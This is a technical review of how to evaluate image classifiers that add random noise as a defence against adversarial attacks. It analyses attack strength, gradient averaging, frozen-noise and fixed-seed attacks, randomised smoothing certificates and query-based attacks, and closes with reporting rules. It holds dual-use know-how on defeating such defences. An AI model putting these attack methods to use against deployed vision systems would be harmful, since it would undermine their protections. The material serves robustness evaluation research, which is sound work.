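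The training losses suggest that the networks adapted less completely to attack-shaped noise than to noise shaped to ordinary image changes. The full, diagonal and identity covariance versions reached almost the same loss with noise shaped to ordinary image changes, but the full-covariance version had a consistently higher loss with attack-shaped noise. If the later layers had learned to ignore this noise completely, it would not have raised the loss. The noise therefore probably still affects predictions, either by hiding attacks or by spoiling the attacker's gradient. However, the attack-shaped noise also had four times the total variance, which may have made it harder to ignore.

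### The runs that would separate the explanations

The experiment's noise-free control gives A(0,0,0). Three more measurements on the existing networks would show much more about the cause:

| Missing result | How to measure it | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A(1,0,0) | Remove the noise after noisy retraining, then attack and score | A result near 33% would point to changed weights. A result near 0% would mean that the gain depends on noise at prediction. |
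| A(1,0,1) | Attack a noise-free copy of the retrained network and score with noise | A result below that of the noisy attack would show masking. |
| A(0,1,1) | Add the noise to the control network without further training, then attack and score | A result near 33% would show that noisy retraining is unnecessary. |

The researchers' main claim is about the shape of the noise, so each measurement should cover diagonal and identity noise as well as full covariance noise. For example, if full covariance and diagonal noise gave the same A(1,0,0), the 25-point benefit of correlations under AutoPGD would depend entirely on noise at prediction. The A(1,0,1) runs could then show whether masking had inflated that benefit.

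### Noise combined with a bilateral filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, kept the noise independent and changed the processing after it. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, then applies a bilateral filter several times. The filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are nearby and similar in colour, which smooths the image while preserving its edges.

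The noise and filter are on during both training and prediction. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.03, a standard network with ten filter passes gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | AutoPGD, 10 steps, one gradient per step | PGD, 50 steps, two averaged gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
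| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Under both attacks, combining noise and filtering gained more than the sum of their separate gains. This did not happen on a set of ten ImageNet classes, where noise alone did about as well as the combination.

The second attack roughly halved the accuracy of the noisy networks. The attack's extra steps may explain part of the drop. It also averaged only two gradients per step, which is very few. In the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient has the wrong sign on 40% of draws, averaging two draws lowers that figure only to 36%. The networks' true robustness could therefore be well below 18.9%.

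#### An attack that leaves out the noise

Stalder and colleagues did not report A(1,0,0), so their results don't separate the effect of noisy training from that of noise at prediction. They did run TABPDA, an attack close to A(1,0,1), in which they computed the gradient through the filter without the noise, then tested the perturbation on the noisy defence.

When they added the defence to adversarially trained networks, it raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budgets under every attack in that comparison, including TABPDA. They conclude that a substantial part of the gain is real. They also suspect that masking by the filter explains some of the larger gains at bigger budgets, because those gains were smaller under TABPDA.

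The paper's evidence for real robustness is weaker than it looks, because TABPDA is not a strong attack. On the ImageNet classes, it left an undefended network, with no noise or filter to hinder it, at 16.1% accuracy, while AutoPGD left the same network at 10.9%.

TABPDA also treats the filtered noise-free image as the average output of the noisy defence. That would be correct for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values. Without noise, two neighbouring pixels with the same brightness get full similarity weight. With the CIFAR-10 settings, noise makes them differ by about 0.25, which cuts that weight to about 0.04 on the first pass. The attacker's noise-free copy therefore smooths the image much more than the real defence does, and its gradient may be a poor guide for the attack.

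The paper's claim to have beaten the previous record also depends on the choice of attack. The largest network with the defence scored 74.3% under standard AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the best earlier network in the comparison. When the attack used gradient averaging, the defended network scored 73.0%, below the earlier network's 73.7%.

The gain is larger for a medium-sized network. It scored 64.4% when trained without the defence. When trained with it, the network scored 70.9% when AutoAttack averaged gradients. Running the defended network with the filter on and the noise off would show how much of that 6.5-point gain depends on noise at prediction.

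## How to attack a randomised model

An attack that leaves out the noise can be too weak, as TABPDA probably was against the bilateral filter. An attack that averages the noisy gradient over too few draws can also be too weak. Which weakness matters more depends on the size of the noise, the shape of the function and the attacker's step size.

### What the attacker loses by not knowing the draw

Däubener and Fischer showed that, for linear scores, an attack on a random network fails when margin / (‖g‖ cos φ) exceeds the attack's length, where g is the gradient and φ is the angle between the attack and the most damaging direction. A wider angle therefore protects the network. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with random weights, input noise or dropout. In a check on 100 images, the linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations. Their condition for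 smooth networks was too strict to be much use, because it adds L/2 times the perturbation's length to the denominator. L limits how fast the gradient can change, and it could be as high as 20. At that value, with scores between 0 and 1, no image can meet the condition once the perturbation is longer than about 0.32, unless the attack points away from the most damaging direction.

Däubener and Fischer also found that accuracy fell for every network as the attacker went from 1 gradient sample to 100, and in some cases 1,000. Increasing the number of draws at prediction from 1 to 100 mattered much less, changing accuracy under attack by less than one point for five of the six networks. The sixth gained 3.3 points, but its clean accuracy rose by 6.6.

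They argue that random networks keep an advantage even against unlimited sampling, because the attacker still can't know which draws the network will use, so some angle always remains between the attack direction and the gradient of the draw used. Their own algebra suggests that this advantage is small. Suppose the average gradient has length 1, and each draw adds random components of total length 3 at right angles to it. A single draw's gradient then has length √10, or about 3.16, and lies about 72° from the average. If the attacker follows the average gradient, the draw's longer gradient exactly makes up for the angle, since 3.16 × cos 72° is about 1. The margin therefore falls by as much, on average, as it would in a network without the random components. The angle only makes the attack weaker than one by someone who knew the draw in advance.

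Using too few samples weakens the attack. In the same example, a perturbation based on 1 draw has 32% of the full effect, one based on 10 draws has 73%, and one based on 100 draws has 96%.

Networks with more random predictions were more robust in these experiments. With 100 draws at prediction, the CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.6 scored 47.0% under attack, compared with 42.8% for a rate of 0.3. Däubener and Fischer attribute such differences largely to wider angles, but the two networks also differed in training, and the average gradient was 16% shorter at the higher rate. A quenched-noise attack on both networks would show how much of the 4.2-point difference comes from the weights.

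### Wrong signs and small steps

Suppose one component of the gradient is normally distributed over noise draws, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. If the chance of a wrong sign is p, a signed step makes on average 1 − 2p steps of progress:

| Gradients averaged per step | Wrong sign | Average progress per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.08 |
| 25 | 31% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.68 |
| 400 | 2% | 0.95 |

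Averaging gradients looks inefficient here. An attacker who can compute 400 gradients makes 32 steps' worth of progress by taking a separate step with each one, but less than one step's worth by averaging all 400 into a single step.

The perturbation budget changes the comparison, because a pixel that wanders can't go beyond ε in either direction. With steps of ε/4 and one gradient per step, the pixel keeps drifting back, and in the long run it sits on average only 26% of the way from its original value to the right edge. With steps of ε/20 it gets 71% of the way, and with steps of ε/100 it gets 94%. Averaging 100 gradients also gets it 94% of the way, with steps of ε/4. The attack with tiny steps needs more than 1,000 gradients to get there and the averaged attack needs roughly 600. (All of this assumes that the gradient's distribution doesn't change as the image moves.)

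Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, a paper from 2022, found the same pattern in real defences. They repeated earlier successful attacks with averaging switched off, and in some cases smaller steps:

| Defence | Gradients per image with averaging | Success | Gradients per image without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
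| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The randomness in the last two defences evidently hid very little of the gradient, and plain PGD with enough steps would have broken both. Athalye and colleagues had broken them with averaged gradients in 2018, which suggested that the randomness had been hiding the gradient.

Averaging gradients did help against stronger noise. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. At a noise level of 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack that averaged ten gradients at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one that used a single gradient at each of 1,000 steps succeeded on 34.8%. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also shows, in its appendix, that averaged attacks work best with larger steps and single-gradient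 attacks with smaller ones. A test that changes the number of gradients per step but keeps the step size fixed can therefore make averaging look better or worse than it is.

### Three gradients to compare

An attacker can compute the gradient with the noise off, with one frozen draw of the noise, or averaged over many draws. For a linear score with noise on the input, w · (x + η), all three equal w. If the noise is on the weights instead, the noise-free gradient and the average are still w, but a frozen draw gives w + η, so the attacker steps in the wrong direction.

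In the linear case, the noise-free gradient is the best choice because it gives the exact average with a single gradient computation, whereas sampling might need 400 gradients to get 98% of the signs right. This explains why removing Gaussian noise worked as well as averaging ten gradients in Wang and colleagues' fixed-randomness attack.

The noise-free gradient fails when the function bends a lot over the range that the noise covers. Suppose the margin depends on one input as 0.5x − 0.1 sin(10x), which is a steady slope with a ripple on it. At x = 0 the ripple outweighs the slope, and the gradient is −0.5. Gaussian noise on x averages the ripple away, multiplying it by e^(−50σ²):

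| Noise σ | Average gradient at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.38 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.20 | +0.36 |

At σ = 0.2, lowering x reduces the average margin, but an attacker who follows the noise-free gradient raises x. The gradient from a frozen noise draw has the wrong sign 41% of the time, and further steps don't correct the error because they reuse the same draw. Drawing new noise at each step would gradually average the errors out.

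An evaluator usually can't tell in advance which case applies to a deep network, so they should run all three attacks, score them with fresh noise, and report the strongest. The frozen-noise attack is rarely the strongest when the network draws new noise at prediction. It is useful mainly because the evaluator can also score it on the noise draw it was computed on, and a large gap between the two scores shows that the defence relies heavily on changing the noise. Closed-form gradients like those of Arous and colleagues are a fourth option where a designer can derive them.

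Combining the attacks image by image gives a lower and more accurate bound than picking the attack with the best overall success rate, but random scoring biases that bound downward. Suppose each of three perturbations leaves an image correctly classified on 80% of draws. If the evaluator scores each one once and counts the image as broken when any of them succeeds, the image survives only 51% of the time, although no single perturbation lowers its survival rate below 80%. The evaluator should choose the best perturbation for each image using one set of draws and measure its success on another.

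### Does tolerance to noise remove the protection?

Gao and colleagues also make a more fundamental argument against random preprocessing. If a network gives the same answer for every draw of the noise, the noise can't be protecting it. But designers have to train their networks to tolerate the noise, or clean accuracy collapses, and the better this training works, the less protection the noise should give.

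They prove this for a simple classifier. The label is −1 or +1, and a single feature x is normally distributed around the label with variance 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. "Training" means moving the decision threshold to suit the shifted inputs. The last column here multiplies the two before it, to give the share of all inputs that are still correct after the attack:

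| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as the paper defines it | Share of all inputs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, adjusted threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, adjusted threshold, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The paper's measure covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The noise raises this measure from 59.4% to 70.4% because it makes the classifier get vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, so they are not counted. By the usual definition of robust accuracy, the noise gave no protection at any stage, so training had none to remove. Under a weaker attack that moves x by up to 0.5, the noise lowers the share of inputs still classified correctly from 69% to 61%, and the adjusted threshold brings it back only to 64%. Gao and colleagues similarly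 argue that the apparent robustness of these defences results from errors the noise introduces.

The theorem doesn't cover how noisy training changes the weights. With a single feature, training can only move the threshold, so it can't shift weight from faint features to strong ones. That shift made the noise-trained linear classifier discussed earlier more robust. VOneResNet50 and StochCochResNet50 both kept an advantage with their noise switched off.

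The experiments support the argument in the case of some defences, including BaRT, which applies several random transformations, such as blurring and swirling, to each image. Retraining a network on images transformed this way raised its clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack succeeded against it nearly every time.

The evidence on Gaussian noise is less clear. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 networks with randomised smoothing before and after retraining them on noisy images, using 100 steps and 20 averaged gradients per step at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

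| Noise σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attack succeeded more often after retraining. But before retraining, the networks at the three higher noise levels were close to guessing among ten classes, so they had no useful robustness to lose. After retraining, the attack became much less successful as the noise increased, although the networks with moderate noise were still fairly accurate. The attack was targeted, so ordinary robust accuracy would be lower than these figures suggest. Even so, the noise gave some protection after the networks had learned to tolerate it.

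The remaining protection may come from the changed weights. The researchers noticed that perturbations against ImageNet networks trained with more noise looked smoother, and concluded that training had smoothed the gradients. They treat this smoothing as a loss of the protection that randomness gave, but it would also be expected if noisy training had made the network itself more robust. A quenched-noise attack on the four retrained networks would help decide between these explanations.

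### Replacing the noise with a fixed seed

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend testing a deterministic version of every random defence. They build one by resetting the random seed before each prediction, so the network uses the same noise every time. An attack on this version is a frozen-noise attack, scored with the same noise that was used to craft it.

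Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed versions of three defences on CIFAR-10. The two versions of randomised smoothing were about equally robust once each prediction used at least five noisy copies of the image. Another defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to be more likely under an energy-based model. Its two versions had nearly identical robustness even with one copy. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's robustness comes from averaging over nearby images, and the other defence's from the adjustment step.

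The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Its robust accuracy was 88% with new noise every time, 67% with a fixed seed, and 83% when it alternated between two seeds. With three seeds, it matched the original defence.

Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps 76% of the robustness, but the 21 points it loses are at least as interesting. Three known noise patterns contain hardly any randomness, and an attacker can average over them exactly with three gradients. If such an attack brought the three-seed version down to about 67%, most of the 21 points would come from masking. If accuracy stayed near 88%, few perturbations within reach of the attack would fool the model under most of the three patterns, and the gain would look real. Either result would also help in assessing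 the original defence. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* had already questioned whether 100 steps with 20 to 30 gradient samples were enough against DiffPure, though its researchers lacked the resources for a full test.

A deterministic network also allows a direct check on the gradient. Lucas and colleagues took a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image, tested a grid of points in it, and checked whether PGD restricted to the same slice found the misclassified regions. A six-dimensional grid with nine values per axis has 531,441 points. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found a misclassified point for every image that was vulnerable in the slice. They also tested k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that masks its gradients by keeping only a layer's largest outputs. In six dimensions, PGD with 20 restarts found misclassified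 points for 83% of the vulnerable images, while the grid found them for all. The same test would be a good addition to any quenched-noise attack, where the main remaining worry is a flat loss.

#### Attackers who can try again

The second argument against randomness is that it gives an attacker more chances, because submitting the same input again can produce a different answer, whereas a deterministic network gives the same answer every time. If a random network classifies an input correctly with probability p, it classifies it correctly in all of N independent attempts with probability pᴺ, which is 36% for p = 0.95 and N = 20.

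Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, without any adversarial perturbation. They grouped the results into votes and calculated how often repeated submissions of the same image would all get the right label. Randomised smoothing did worse than its fixed-seed version for every number of votes they tried, including the 100 its designers used.

This matters for systems such as spam or malware filters, where an attacker can easily make many attempts and may need only one success. But the comparison holds only if the attacker resubmits the same input. An attacker who submits 20 different perturbations gets a new chance with each one, even against a deterministic network.

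### Voting and certified smoothing

A defender can make repeated attempts less effective by taking a majority vote over several noise draws. If the model classifies an image correctly on 60% of draws and there are only two classes, a vote over 101 draws is wrong about 2% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one mistake is still about a third. With 1,001 draws, that chance is negligible. But a vote over that many draws gives almost the same answer every time, so the defence no longer relies on unpredictability.

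In Gao and colleagues' simple classifier, a vote over many noise draws gives exactly the same decisions as the undefended classifier, because the decision rule is a single threshold and the noise is symmetrical after the adjustment. This needn't happen in a deep network. In the ripple example, averaging over noise removed most of the ripple, so the attacker faced a different function from the noise-free one. Voting can therefore help even when the attacker knows everything about the noise except the values drawn.

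Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, use voting in this way, as a practical defence added to adversarial training and injected noise. They report 60.4% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 11.7 points above the best earlier result. Because the network votes, this figure is convincing only if the attack was a strong attempt to fool more than half the draws. Their method also builds on parametric noise injection, which later turned out to mask its gradient.

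Nemcovsky and colleagues also compare voting with averaging the class probabilities. With two classes, a correct class that has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three draws wins the vote but loses the average. They consider averaging easier to attack because even perturbations that change no label shift the average. A vote also has no gradient, but an attacker can use the gradient of the averaged probabilities to attack it, so the lack of a gradient should not count as protection.

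Randomised smoothing has a stronger defence of its randomness, because it comes with a proof. Gaussian noise partly hides a perturbation δ, which moves the noise distribution by only ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. If a class wins on a share p of draws for the original image, its share for the altered image is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, that radius is 1.16.

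But this guarantee covers only a limited region. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74, and covering it at σ = 0.5 would require p above 0.9997. Nemcovsky and colleagues measured robustness instead of certifying it because, they say, researchers had found no practical L∞ certificates of this kind.

The guarantee also depends on fresh noise. A defender estimates p from a finite sample, and even if all of 100 draws agree, the true p could still be as low as 0.93 (at 99.9% confidence). With a fixed, known seed, the attacker could search for a perturbation that fools those particular 100 draws, which would make the estimate uninformative about that perturbation. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the seed invalidates the certificate, though their attack did no better against the fixed version. A sensible compromise is to deploy certified smoothing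 with fresh noise and test it with both fresh and fixed noise.

### Noise against attackers who can only send queries

Noise is more useful when the attacker can't compute gradients. A score-based black-box attack sends the system slightly different images and watches how the returned scores change. For a random direction u and a small distance μ, the attacker estimates the slope as

( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

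and combines the estimates for many directions. The difference in the top line is tiny, so even weak noise can swamp it. Suppose the score changes by 0.001 and each query has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. To make the change twice as large as its standard error, the attacker has to repeat the pair of queries about 800 times.

Many systems limit or charge for queries, so an 800-fold increase can be a real obstacle. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing helps against attackers with few queries, and Gao makes the same exception in slides after otherwise calling these defences "not promising". But an attacker who works out which transformations the system uses could simulate them on a private copy and do the averaging there.

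In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) survey defences that add noise to the input or output, and one from 2026 that multiplies a network's scores by a random factor. They object that attackers can average out all of this randomness or make more queries. Their deterministic alternative alters the returned probabilities so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one, while the top label stays the same.

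Javeri and colleagues object that an attacker can average noise away. Their defence instead biases the scores consistently, so averaging doesn't help. It masks gradients by design, and they claim only that it protects against score-based queries. A white-box attacker can ignore the altered scores, and an attacker who uses only the returned labels would see no change. Noise on the input, by contrast, affects labels as well as scores.

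### What to report

An evaluation of a defence that uses noise in both training and prediction needs the five accuracies defined earlier, A(0,0,0), A(1,0,0), A(0,1,1), A(1,1,1) and A(1,0,1), each with the corresponding clean accuracy. The attacks for A(0,1,1) and A(1,1,1) should average gradients over noise draws, and any scoring with noise should use fresh draws.

The deployed defence is at most as robust as the lower of A(1,1,1) and A(1,0,1). Choosing the more damaging perturbation for each image can lower this limit further. The comparison also includes a frozen-noise attack, scored on both the noise draw it used and fresh draws. Some designs, such as random paths or zero-mean random filters, have no noise-free version, so a fixed seed has to stand in for the noise-free network.

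The evaluator should raise the number of gradients per step until accuracy stops falling, for example through 1, 10, 100 and 400, and retune the step size at each level. Reporting both the gradients per step and the number of steps lets readers calculate the total number of gradients. The choice of loss also affects the attack's strength. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a deterministic Tiny ImageNet network with AutoPGD. They measured 37.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 31.3% with a targeted loss based on score differences, a gap as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to noise.

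The attack, the choice between perturbations and the final scoring should each use separate noise draws. Each kind of network also needs several training runs with different seeds. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so an effect of 2 points could easily be chance.

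**Scoring rule.** Robust accuracy should cover all test images, including those the network got wrong before the attack. The report also has to say how many draws go into each prediction, how the network combines them, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose that after an attack, 50 of 100 images are right on 90% of draws, 30 on 60% and 20 on 10%. With two classes, the same perturbations give these accuracies:

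| Prediction | One attempt | All of 20 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 65% | 6% |
| Majority of 101 draws | 79% | 70% |
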